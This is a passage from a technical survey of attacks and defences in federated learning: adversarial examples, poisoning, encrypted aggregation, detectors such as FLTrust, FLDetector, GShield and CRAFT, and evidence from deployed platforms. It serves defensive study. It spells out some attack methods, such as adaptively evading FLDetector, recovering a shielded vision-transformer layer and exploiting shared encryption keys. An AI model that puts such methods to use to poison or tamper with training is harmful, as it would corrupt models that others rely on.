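| FGSM (one step) | 57.2 / 99.3 | 23.9 / 75.6 | 84.8 / 90.9 | 27.5 / 94.0 |
| PGD (repeated steps) | 1.2 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 81.3 | 0.0 / 74.1 | 0.0 / 93.9 |
| MIM (steps with momentum) | 6.2 / 98.7 | 0.0 / 95.9 | 0.0 / 83.1 | 0.0 / 97.4 |
| C&W (also minimises the change) | 0.0 / 99.1 | 0.0 / 95.2 | 0.0 / 98.0 | 0.0 / 99.3 |
| APGD (adapts its step size) | 0.0 / 90.6 | 0.0 / 57.1 | 0.0 / 57.3 | 0.0 / 86.5 |

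Pelta protected transformers better than convolutional networks. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that $\delta$ still contains spatial information in a convolutional network, so an attacker can stretch it to see roughly where to change the image.

The sixth attack, SAGA, combines the gradients of two models to fool a system that picks one of them at random for each image. Shielding both models raised the system's accuracy under attack from 27% to 99% on CIFAR-10, from 12% to 91% on CIFAR-100 and from 11% to 87% on ImageNet. Shielding only the transformer made the other model more vulnerable. That model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 25% to 0.3%, because the attack then concentrated on the model whose gradients were still exposed.

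The estimated memory use was under 16 MB for the pair of models, nearly all of it for the transformer. The first layers of BiT-M-R101x3 needed only 65 KB. Queyrut and colleagues simulated the shield by withholding values from the attacker. They didn't run the models in a real TEE or measure their speed, and they excluded side channels.

A more determined attacker would probably do better than these results suggest. Queyrut and colleagues mention that such an attacker could train a replacement for the hidden layers, or start from the first layers of a published model if the federation had used one. They also state that Pelta does not defend against black-box attacks, which need only the model's outputs.

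The shielded part of a vision transformer may even be easy to recover exactly. It multiplies each patch of the image by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector for the patch's position. The result has to leave the TEE because it is the input to the readable layers. If the attacker can read it outside the TEE, subtracting the outputs for two images cancels the position vectors and leaves the difference between the patches, multiplied by the matrix. A colour patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 values, so 768 independent differences determine the matrix. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 patches, so five well-chosen images would be enough. Queyrut and colleagues chose which layers to shield with the aim of preventing such recovery, but they didn't test an attacker who tries it.

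### Training on a model that only the server can decrypt

The second design needs no special hardware. The server encrypts $w^t$ under a homomorphic key that only it holds, then sends the encrypted parameters to the client. The client computes an encrypted update from them and returns it for the server to decrypt.

A model with one parameter shows how this is possible. Suppose the model predicts $wx$, and the client has a record with $x = 3$ and $y = 5$. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

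$$\Delta = -0.1\,(3w-5)\cdot 3 = -0.9w + 1.5$$

The client knows −0.9 and 1.5, so it can multiply the encrypted $w$ by −0.9 and add 1.5. If $w$ is 2, the server decrypts the result as −0.3. The client has computed a correct update without learning $w$ or the result.

Neural networks are much harder, because training them means multiplying encrypted values by one another many times in a row. Each multiplication adds noise to the encrypted values, and too much noise makes them impossible to decrypt. Functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, also have no exact equivalent in schemes that offer only addition and multiplication. In 2019, Kairouz and colleagues wrote that even the best systems needed substantial computing resources for a single round of training a deep network.

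The server holds the key, so it could decrypt each client's update separately, which would compromise the client's privacy. The system has to force the server to combine the updates before decrypting them, for example by having clients add random masks that cancel in the sum.

### Most encrypted systems let clients read the model

Papers on homomorphic encryption in federated learning usually describe a different arrangement, in which the clients hold the key. This hides updates from the server, but every client can still decrypt the global model.

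Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) describe a typical example in *Federated Learning*. A trusted third party gives every client the same pair of homomorphic keys, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. The server gets no decryption key. Each client also receives its own key for PASTA, an ordinary cipher that requires much less computation. A client encrypts its local model with PASTA, encrypts its PASTA key homomorphically and sends both to the server. The server then runs the PASTA decryption on homomorphically encrypted values, which converts the local model into homomorphic form without revealing it. The server adds up the converted models and returns the encrypted result, which all clients can decrypt.

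With 12 clients and the MNIST digits, the model reached 97.6% accuracy, 1.3 percentage points lower than without encryption. Clients uploaded over 2,000 times less data than with homomorphic encryption alone. But the server's computation rose about 15,621-fold for each client that trained.

Correia and colleagues assume that all clients are honest, which is essential because the clients share a key. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a malicious client, Eve, could exploit that key. Eve intercepts the two encrypted items that another client, Alice, sends to the server. She can't decrypt Alice's local model directly, but she has the homomorphic key that decrypts Alice's PASTA key. With the PASTA key, she can decrypt the local model and try to reconstruct Alice's data from it. Eve can then see a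 single client's update separately, as the server usually can.

Costa and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, Alice adds a secret random mask to her PASTA key before encrypting it, and the server subtracts the mask from the encrypted value. Eve would get only the masked key, which is useless to her. Masking added about 0.02 seconds of computing for a client. In the second, Alice wraps the encrypted key in a second layer of encryption that only the server can remove. This added less than 0.4 seconds and increased uploads by 22% to 31%. An ordinary encrypted connection to the server should also stop Eve from intercepting anything useful.

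Neither remedy helps if a client colludes with the server, because that client could give the server the shared key, which would let it decrypt every other client's local model. Both papers assume that no client does this.

Costa and colleagues list the confidentiality of the aggregated model among their guarantees, but this protection lasts only until the clients decrypt the model. The clients also learn the total amount of data, which they need not learn in ordinary federated averaging. The encryption scheme can't easily divide, so the server sends the weighted sum and the clients divide it by this total. A client that knows the total also knows its own weight in the average, which it needs to boost a false update accurately.

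*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) puts a trusted execution environment on the server so that clients can verify the aggregation program. This protects clients from the server, but it doesn't hide the global model from them.

### BlindFL and partial updates

*BlindFL* (Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues, 2025) also encrypts updates with keys that the clients share, but each client sends only some layers of its local model. The server chooses the layers so that it receives a fixed number of copies of each. With ten clients and five copies of each layer, a client sends half of its layers. Every client still receives and decrypts the complete global model, which is hidden only from the server.

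Sending fewer layers reduces the overhead of encryption. For a small network on MNIST, sending half of the layers cut each client's encrypted upload from 60 MB to 30 MB and the server's aggregation time from 139 to 76 seconds, while accuracy stayed at about 98.7%. Without encryption, the full update was 2.2 MB and aggregation took 1.8 seconds. When clients sent only a fifth of their layers, accuracy was 98.4% on MNIST and 75.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.8% and 78.7% for full updates.

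Gronberg and colleagues also see partial updates as a defence against malicious clients that try to reconstruct other clients' images. They tested a very strong attacker, who had already isolated the exact gradient of a single target image from the change in the global model, but only for the layers the victim had sent. They found that reconstructions became much worse as the victim sent fewer layers, and they recommend sending at most two thirds of them. The test used an untrained network and one gradient at a time, but an attacker who sees the victim send different layers in different rounds might be able to combine them.

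With partial updates, each client reveals fewer layers, but averaging hides those layers less well because the server averages each one over fewer clients. If the server collects only two copies of a layer, a malicious client that sent one of them and knows the averaging weights can subtract its own contribution and obtain the other client's layer exactly. In an ordinary average of ten clients, it would learn only the sum of the other nine contributions.

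The same arithmetic applies to poisoning. One of ten clients with equal data normally has a weight of 0.1 in every layer. With five copies of each layer, it has a weight of 0.2 in half of the layers. With two copies, it has a weight of 0.5 in a fifth of the layers. Gronberg and colleagues claim that partial updates significantly impede poisoning, but in their attack experiments they assume that the poisoning has succeeded and measure only the reconstruction.

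BlindFL also creates new keys for every round, so an old key can't decrypt new messages. It releases the decryption key only after all clients have sent their layers. But a client that stored another client's message earlier in the round could decrypt it once the key arrives, unless the connection has its own encryption.

### What hiding the model achieves

A client that can't read the global model can't copy it, calculate exact gradients from it or subtract one version from the next. Hiding the model therefore defeats the reconstruction attacks described earlier, which all need the aggregate. The proofs that hidden intermediate models improve privacy also depend on clients being unable to read them. Poisoners lose information too, since attacks such as XFED use successive global models to decide how far their malicious updates can deviate without looking unusual.

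A client that can't see the global model can still attack in several ways. It can train on false data, since it supplies the data. If it can see the model's predictions, it can query the model, and Kairouz and colleagues warn that an attacker can often reconstruct parameters from predictions alone. It can also craft deceptive inputs on a stand-in model. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, this worked almost as well as using the real model. Side channels are a particular worry because the attacker owns the device and can study it indefinitely.

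Encryption with the server's key also doesn't stop a client from tampering with its update. In the example with one parameter, the client can multiply the encrypted update by −10 without knowing its value, and the server will decrypt 3.0 instead of −0.3. The client can shrink all the model's parameters in the same way, which is the direction XFED uses, but it would have to guess how much to shrink them. If the server combines the updates before decrypting them, it can't check their individual sizes.

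### Secrecy and attestation

A TEE prevents this tampering through attestation, which lets the server accept an update only if the approved program produced it, and that program doesn't boost updates or reverse their signs. This protection doesn't depend on hiding the model, so a system could have it and still let clients read the model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes a similar design. A TEE holds the model and the training logic but sends the heavy gradient calculations to an ordinary GPU, then repeats a random sample of them to check the results. The GPU presumably needs the model's parameters, so its owner could read them but would risk detection if it falsified the gradients.

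The table compares the designs, assuming that the hardware and the encryption hold.

| What a malicious client might do | Encryption with the server's key | Attested training, hidden model | Attested training, readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model or calculate exact gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Read the change between global models | No | No | Yes |
| Scale or replace its update | Yes | No | No |
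| Train on false data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Query the model | Only if the server decrypts the predictions | Only if the program shows predictions | Yes |

Attestation probably protects against poisoning better than secrecy does. The most damaging attacks in the earlier experiments sent false updates, which attestation rules out. When Fang and colleagues' attacker could alter only its training data, it did far less harm, even though it knew every client's data. Newer data-poisoning attacks may narrow this gap, and an attacker using them would benefit from being able to read the model. Secrecy protects better against a client inferring other clients' data, because an honest-but-curious client runs the approved program anyway and attestation doesn't restrict it.

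### The cost to honest clients

Honest clients can't inspect a hidden model that they run. A hospital could test it for a backdoor only by trying inputs, and it couldn't compare successive models to catch a server that had tampered with them. It might also need the TEE or the server's help to use the finished model.

The loss is greater with a TEE, because the hospital can't read the messages that leave its machine. An encrypted message that should contain an update might contain patient records, and the hospital would have to trust the program not to send them. With server-keyed encryption, the hospital can at least see and control the calculation that produces each message.

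Attestation can restore some of this trust if clients can use it too, not only the server. A hospital needs to know that the hash belongs to a program whose source code it has read, so the code must be published and the build must give everyone the same result. SecFL meets part of this requirement by having the clients agree on the permitted code in advance. Inside the TEE, the approved program could also check each new model for tampering and report only whether it passed. This check would replace the hospital's own inspection, but it would have to be designed in advance.

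## Tests of server-side defences against malicious updates

A server that can't verify how its clients train has to judge the updates they send. It can limit the size of each update, compare it with one the server computes itself, or look for signs that the sender is malicious. The hardest test for any of these defences is an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. Server code is sometimes public, and a defence that depends on secrecy stops working once someone leaks the code.

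### Limits on the size of an update

The simplest defence is the size limit $B$ from the earlier calculations, which researchers call norm bounding or clipping. For a whole update, the limit applies to its length:

$$\Delta_n \leftarrow \Delta_n\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{B}{\lVert\Delta_n\rVert}\right)$$

The server needs no data for this, but it has to know how long each update is.

Keeping the length limit $B$ secret adds almost no protection, because an attacker who doesn't know it can send an update a thousand times too long, and the server will shrink it to exactly $B$ without changing its direction. The defence accepts updates in any direction, so a group of attackers who push the same way in every round can still move the model a long way.

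Size limits work best against a few attackers who need to boost their updates. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues reported in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that clipping updates to a maximum size and adding a little noise weakened backdoors on a handwriting dataset without hurting the model's overall performance. Larger groups of attackers don't need to boost theirs. The XFED attack, which uses false updates of ordinary size, ruined a model that the server protected with a size limit and clustering.

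### Comparing updates with a small trusted dataset

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a reference point that clients can't corrupt. The server collects a small clean dataset, which they call the root dataset, and trains on it in every round just as a client would. This produces the server's own update, $\Delta_0$. The server then gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and $\Delta_0$, with negative values set to zero:

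$$TS_n = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_n\cdot\Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_n\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right)$$

Finally, it rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_n TS_n\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_n\rVert}\,\Delta_n}{\sum_n TS_n}$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). Two honest clients send (0.6, 0.8) and (1.6, −1.2). The server gives them scores of 0.6 and 0.8, shrinks the second update to (0.8, −0.6), and gets a weighted average of (0.71, 0). A malicious client that sends (−50, 0) gets a score of zero and has no effect. If it sends (6, −8) instead, it gets a score of 0.6 and the result becomes (0.68, −0.24). An attacker can therefore still influence the model, but only with updates that point partly in the same direction as the server's.

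Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against an attacker who knew the server's update, every client's update and the aggregation rule. The server computed its update from a root dataset of fewer than 100 examples. The attacker started from false updates designed to defeat the trimmed mean, then adjusted their directions step by step to push FLTrust's result as far as possible in the wrong direction. Even with 60% of clients malicious, the error on MNIST was 4%, the same as under federated averaging without an attack. An attack designed to defeat Krum raised Krum's error from 10% to 90%.

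This is good evidence that FLTrust doesn't rely on the attacker's ignorance, although a better search might find a stronger attack. Cao and colleagues also prove that the global model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, a single local step, and root data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset. With a million parameters and 100 examples, this factor is 100, so the bound guarantees little for a neural network.

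FLTrust was the defence that held up best against XFED, the attack designed by Mouri and colleagues. They object that keeping a trusted dataset on the server breaks the premise of federated learning that data stays with the clients. Cao and colleagues, who designed FLTrust, had already argued that the server doesn't need any client's data because it can collect its own. It could pay people to label a hundred digits, and Google has its employees type with Gboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction.

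This reply is convincing for digit recognition and keyboard prediction, but less so for a federation of hospitals, where the coordinator may have no patients and a hundred records may not include a single case of a rare disease. FLTrust works only if the root data doesn't differ too much from the clients' data. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers test defences, studies only defences that don't use such a dataset, because a real server might not have one.

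### Finding the malicious clients

A server with validation data can test how each update affects the global model instead of comparing the updates' directions. In loss-based rejection, the server calculates the model's loss on this data with and without each client's update, then discards the updates that increase the loss most. A targeted attack can pass this test. Bhagoji and colleagues' stealthiest attacker passed a similar accuracy check in almost every round.

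FLDetector, a defence from 2022, needs no data but keeps a record of each client's past updates. It assumes that an honest client's next update is predictable from its last one and from the movement of the global model:

$$\hat\Delta_n^t = \Delta_n^{t-1} + H^t\,(w^t - w^{t-1})$$

The matrix $H^t$ estimates how updates change as the model changes, and the server uses it to predict each client's update. The server measures the distance between the predicted and actual updates, averages it over several rounds and groups the clients by their averages. It then removes the group with the larger distances and restarts training.

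Khan and colleagues designed an attack for this procedure. The malicious client calculates the server's prediction of its update and adds a harmful change as large as the average distance between updates and their predictions. Suppose a client's last update was 0.30, the prediction is 0.24 and updates typically differ from their predictions by 0.03. The attacker sends 0.21, which looks normal. The next prediction starts from 0.21, so the attacker can shift its update by another 0.03 in the following round.

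The table shows the results when 20% of clients are malicious and the training method is federated averaging. FEMNIST is a handwriting dataset in which each client holds characters written by one person.

| Dataset | Malicious clients that FLDetector missed | Honest clients it removed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% |

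FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST when the attacker didn't adapt. It relied on the attacker not knowing its prediction, but a client that takes part in every round knows most of the inputs to that prediction, namely its own last update and both global models. The client may also be able to estimate $H^t$ from the broadcasts.

### What happens when researchers correct the tests

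FLDetector's perfect scores came from tests that were too easy. Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers on defences and found six common faults in the papers' tests. They then repeated some of the tests without these faults, usually with 20% of clients malicious.

| Fault | How common it was | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset that resists attacks by itself | About 30% of papers relied on MNIST | An attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by 2% or less on MNIST, but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
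| Similar data on every client | About 50% | With the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was 80% with moderately uneven data and 59% with very uneven data |
| A training method that learns slowly | About 40% | An attack on MNIST lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% with the slow method, but only from 98% to 96% with federated averaging |
| No test with a large population of devices | About 76% | An attack on the plain average had no effect when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious |
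| Only weak attacks | About 40% | On the very uneven data, a stronger attack lowered accuracy to 51% instead of 59% |
| Only overall accuracy | About 96% | In an attacked CIFAR-10 model, overall accuracy was 48%, but the average over the ten classes was 27% |

The faults have a cumulative effect. In the mildest of the Fashion-MNIST tests with very uneven data, the trimmed mean lost nine percentage points to the attack. With a more realistic split of the data and the stronger attack, it lost 35 points.

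Some corrections to the tests made the defences look better. Faster training left attackers less time, and larger client populations made attacks harder to carry out. The large-scale test used posts from about 340,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. An attacker with 20% of the clients did serious damage in that test, but would have had to control more than 60,000 devices.

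The corrections also changed the assessment of FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model after the server has identified the attackers. It replays the training from stored updates and estimates what the honest clients would have sent. On MNIST, it restored accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, it fell short of the original by 11 and 19 points. In one comparison, retraining without the attackers reached 80% accuracy, while FedRecover reached 76% with the same amount of communication. FedRecover also depends on accurate detection. When the server misjudged 30% of malicious clients and 30% of honest ones, accuracy recovered only to 67% on a task where it was originally 82%.

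### Two newer detectors

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the server learn what normal updates look like before any attack begins. During the first 5 to 15 rounds, the server assumes that all clients are honest. It measures how similar the clients' last-layer updates are to one another and groups the clients into two clusters. It then calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity scores in the larger, denser cluster. In later rounds, it accepts a client with score $s_n$ only if $|s_n-\mu|/\sigma$ is below a threshold.

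The tests used 50 clients with uneven data, and up to a quarter of them flipped the labels of one class. The table shows the percentage of examples in that class that the global model still classified correctly with 25% of clients malicious after five initial rounds without attackers. The alternatives were Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the outlier filter FLAME.

| Dataset | GShield | Best alternative |
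|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 76.8 | 0.2 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network intrusions) | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 | 88.8 |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.9 | 87.3 |

Label flipping is one of the weak attacks that Khan and colleagues warn against relying on, and the published results include no attacker who adapts to GShield. Because the server checks only the last layer, a client that can falsify its update could send an honest last layer and corrupt all the others. Sameera and colleagues present GShield as needing no clean dataset, but the server has to trust every client for the opening rounds, which may be harder to justify than trusting a hundred examples of its own.

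The newer of the two detectors, CRAFT, uses file compression. Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which introduces small errors. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) observe that compression changes honest and malicious updates in different ways. In CRAFT, the server unpacks the updates, puts them on a common scale, and compresses and unpacks them again. It then records five numbers for each update, including the size of the errors, the change in direction and the amount of space saved.

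The server looks for the smallest region of these five-number records that contains more than half of the clients, and trusts clients less the further they are from its centre. With $d_n$ as client $n$'s distance from the centre, divided by the region's radius, the trust weight in the experiments is

$$a_n = \frac{1}{1+(2d_n)^4}$$

A client halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.5, one at the edge has about 0.06, and one at twice that distance has about 0.004. The server then takes a weighted median of the updates.

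Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with 25 clients, nine of them malicious, and similar data on every client. CRAFT had the highest accuracy of seven methods in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Attack | Plain average | Median | Krum | Divide and Conquer | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
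| *A Little Is Enough* | 52.3 | 34.8 | 23.7 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| Min-Max | 19.4 | 10.9 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| PoisonedFL | 10.0 | 13.9 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 56.7 |

Divide and Conquer, an older filter, did about as well as CRAFT. CRAFT's main advantage is that the server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious.

Shome and Eiers also tested an attacker who ran a copy of CRAFT to find the most damaging size for its false update. On CIFAR-10, this attacker did little better than one who didn't adapt. On Fashion-MNIST, it did more damage and occasionally received noticeable weight, though always less than the 36% a plain average would have given it. But the attacker could change only the size of the update, not its direction. A stronger attacker could search for harmful updates that compress like honest ones, since the compression program isn't secret.

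### An attack that stays inside the boundaries

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents BAPerturb, an attack on the assumption behind most of these defences. Each defence in effect draws a boundary around the updates it treats as normal, and BAPerturb looks for harmful updates inside that boundary.

The attacker doesn't know where the centre of the honest updates will be, so it uses the server's broadcast from the previous round as an estimate. It starts from an update near the edge of the acceptable region, then flips the signs of some of its values while keeping the angle to the centre small enough to look normal. Each false update does little by itself, but over many rounds they move the centre. The method depends on whether the defence rejects updates or only reduces their weight, so the attacker needs some idea of which kind the server uses.

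Zhao and colleagues tested 13 aggregation methods against BAPerturb and six other attacks. For CIFAR-10, they simulated 1,000 clients, with a tenth taking part in each round. The table gives the global model's error rate, in per cent, for ten of the methods. An error of 90% is no better than guessing. The lowest errors in the full results were about 11%, so the error without an attack was probably no higher than that.

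| Defence | BAPerturb | Worst of the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 90.0 | 73.9 |
| Median | 83.6 | 78.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 45.6 | 90.0 |
| Divide and Conquer | 84.6 | 57.2 |
| FoolsGold (distrusts updates that resemble each other) | 90.0 | 27.3 |
| FLDetector | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| SignGuard (filters by the signs of the values) | 79.3 | 89.3 |
| FLAME | 17.9 | 76.5 |
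| RoseAgg (reduces the weight of suspicious updates) | 19.9 | 43.6 |

FLAME and RoseAgg largely withstood BAPerturb, but FLAME failed against an older attack that alters only a few of the model's parameters. Every defence in the study had an error above 40% under at least one of the seven attacks. An operator who picks a defence because it withstood the newest attack may therefore be vulnerable to an older one.

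The paper reports only that fewer than half of the clients were malicious. Without the exact share, it is unclear whether a real attacker could carry out this attack on a large population of phones. Zhao and colleagues also didn't include FLTrust, GShield or CRAFT in their tests. GShield looks the most vulnerable of the three, because it judges updates by their similarity to one another, which BAPerturb is designed to keep normal.

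### Detection when the server sees only a sum

Every detector described here examines individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. An operator therefore cannot combine these detectors with secure aggregation, and running without it exposes clients to gradient inversion by the server.

Size limits are the easiest defence to combine with secure aggregation, because the server can apply them to each update without comparing it with others. In RoFL, which Burkhalter, Lycklama and colleagues proposed in 2021, each client hides its update but attaches a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that the update is within the limit. The proof reveals nothing else about the update, and a client can't contribute without it.

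Another approach builds a robust rule out of sums. Sameera and colleagues cite Robust Federated Aggregation, which estimates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The server starts with a guess $z$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_n \beta_n\Delta_n}{\sum_n\beta_n},\qquad \beta_n = \frac{1}{\max(\nu,\ \lVert\Delta_n - z\rVert)}$$

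where $\nu$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each client can calculate its own $\beta_n$, so the server needs only the two sums, which secure aggregation can provide. Outlying updates get small weights. But a malicious client can lie about its weight, and the server has no way to notice, so this method works against false data better than against a client that breaks the protocol.

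The server could also divide clients into small groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the group averages. But one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average. With groups of ten, about 60% of groups have no attackers if 5% of clients are malicious, which is enough for the median, but only about 11% have none if 20% of clients are malicious. Smaller groups tolerate more attackers but hide each client less well.

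Trusted hardware avoids this trade-off. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server could decrypt the updates, run any of the detectors and release only the new global model. The clients would then have to trust the hardware and the approved program instead of the operator.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A hospital that treats mostly children will send updates unlike those of other hospitals, and a detector may mistake it for an attacker. Differences between honest clients also make real attackers harder to detect. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on datasets they had made slightly harder with small changes to the features or labels. It still caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it missed all of them on FEMNIST, where handwriting differs from client to client. They explain that the honest updates on FEMNIST varied so much that the malicious ones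 did not stand out. FLDetector made both kinds of mistake in one test of their adaptive attack on Fashion-MNIST, with the slower training method, when it removed 62% of the honest clients and missed 30% of the malicious ones.

CRAFT's formula can also greatly reduce the weight of honest clients. The trusted region holds just over half of them, so in a round of 25 clients with no attackers, about 12 would have weights of 0.06 or less. This does little harm if all clients have similar data, and in that case CRAFT's accuracy without an attack was close to a plain average's. With uneven data, the clients that differ most could have little influence on the model. Shome and Eiers state that CRAFT is meant for similar or mildly uneven data. In a stress test with more uneven data, it still kept the attackers' combined weight below 2%, but the published results for that test don't show how much weight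 unusual honest clients lost.

GShield learns how much honest clients normally differ before it rejects any client. It did well on uneven data in its tests, but it requires the opening rounds to be trusted. It learns the normal range only from the main cluster, so it may still exclude an honest client that was unusual from the start.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a different remedy, called bucketing, in 2020. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averages differ less than single updates, so an unusual honest client stands out less and its data still contributes to the result. With groups of two, the spread falls by a factor of about 1.4. The share of contaminated values can double, so 20 attackers among 100 clients could spoil 20 of the 50 averages, which the median can still tolerate. With groups of three, they could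 spoil 20 of about 33, and the median's guarantee would no longer hold.

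## Evidence from deployed platforms

In most poisoning experiments so far, the attacker controlled between 10% and 25% of the clients, and those clients often took part in every round. Whether an attacker could do this on a live system depends on how many clients the system has, how often the server selects each one, and what it sends them. Operators have published some of these details, and researchers have tried to use them to make simulations more realistic.

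### What Google and Apple have published

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that Google has used to train language models for its Gboard keyboard. In the older one, phones computed updates from the model that the server sent them. Training a Japanese model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it.

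These figures imply 19.5 million contributions, or 2.3 per participating phone. A typical phone saw two or three of the 3,000 versions of the global model. For an English model, phones had to wait six days between contributions. In the first 5,000 rounds, a phone could take part at most eight times, with at least 561 rounds in between. An attack such as XFED, which estimates a safe size for its false update from successive global models, would have very few global models to work from on a single phone. A compromised phone might be able to join more often if only software on the phone enforces the waiting time.

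The older system used secure aggregation, which prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, and differential privacy, which requires a cap on the size of each update. With 6,500 phones in a round, one phone can move the average by at most 1/6,500 of that cap.

Google's newer system removes most of what a client could attack. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and trusted execution environments on Google's servers do all the training. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log for the programs that may process its data, and only those programs can obtain the decryption keys. The phone no longer trains a local model, sends an update or needs the intermediate global models. A malicious client can still upload false data, but it can't falsify an update or compare successive models. Daly and colleagues designed the system for privacy and easier operation,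 and they didn't test its resistance to poisoning in their experiments.

The change also improved the privacy guarantee. Daly and colleagues measure privacy with zero-concentrated differential privacy, in which a number $\rho$ limits the Rényi divergence of every order $\alpha$ to $\rho\alpha$. For the English model, $\rho$ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the conversion described earlier gives $\varepsilon$ values of about 8.3 and 4.7. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the rate at which people changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same. The largest model Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters, so the results don't yet cover large language models.

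In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) describe Apple's model for choosing which app should handle a request to its virtual assistant. To plan the training on users' devices, they first simulated it with central data. Over 500 rounds, the model reached 85.2% accuracy with 10,000 devices per round and 83.0% with 1,000, compared with 85.6% for central training. The simulations capped each update and added noise for an $\varepsilon$ of 2. When they updated an existing model, training only its top layer worked better than training all of it. If the server accepts changes only to that layer, a malicious client also has less of the model to corrupt.

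Other operators differ in what they let clients see. According to Daly and colleagues, devices in Meta's Papaya system compute gradients, and a TEE on the server combines them. Intel's OpenFL can run training inside TEEs on the clients' own machines, for secrecy and attestation. Daly and colleagues also mention federations of hospitals and of banks, which have far fewer clients.

### How often the server selects a compromised client

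Suppose a share $M$ of a large population is compromised and the server picks $n$ clients at random. The chance that a round includes at least one compromised client is

$$1-(1-M)^n$$

If 0.01% of clients are compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is 0.5% with 50 clients per round and 48% with Gboard's 6,500. If 0.1% are compromised, the chances are 4.9% and 99.9%. An attacker therefore participates in a much larger share of rounds when rounds are large, but each of its clients has less weight in the average.

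In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a small federation to argue that many published attacks assume too much. The server picks 10 of 100 clients in each round, and an attacker wants a 99% chance of controlling at least four of those 10. They calculate that the attacker would have to compromise at least 71 of the 100 clients.

The figure of 71 treats the ten selections as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. A server that picks ten different clients draws without replacement. With $m$ compromised clients, the probability of getting at least four is then

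$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\frac{\binom{m}{k}\binom{100-m}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

This is 98.88% for $m=68$ and 99.09% for $m=69$, so 69 compromised clients are enough.

The requirement of four clients matters much more than this correction. An attacker that needs only one client in a round has to compromise 36 for the same 99% chance of success. With ten compromised clients, at least one will appear in 67% of rounds. One client is enough for some attacks, including that of Bhagoji and colleagues, in which a single client planted a false label by sending a boosted update.

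Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack lasting five rounds has a 0.001% chance of happening when the server picks a tenth of the clients each round. This is the chance that one particular client is picked in five given rounds. If ten clients are compromised and any of them can continue the attack, the chance rises to 13%, and the attacker would wait about 20 rounds on average for five consecutive rounds that each include a compromised client. Random selection is therefore a serious obstacle to an attack that depends on one client seeing consecutive rounds, but a much smaller obstacle to a group of clients running the same program.

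### The case that poisoning is a minor risk

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the literature greatly overstates how many clients an attacker could control. Two of the four authors worked at Google, and the other two had designed the Min-Max attack. They put Gboard's installations at about a billion, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy or infect the phones, gain deep access to each one, avoid malware scanners and keep up with changes to the training software. They argue that anyone who could do all this could make more money by stealing bank logins.

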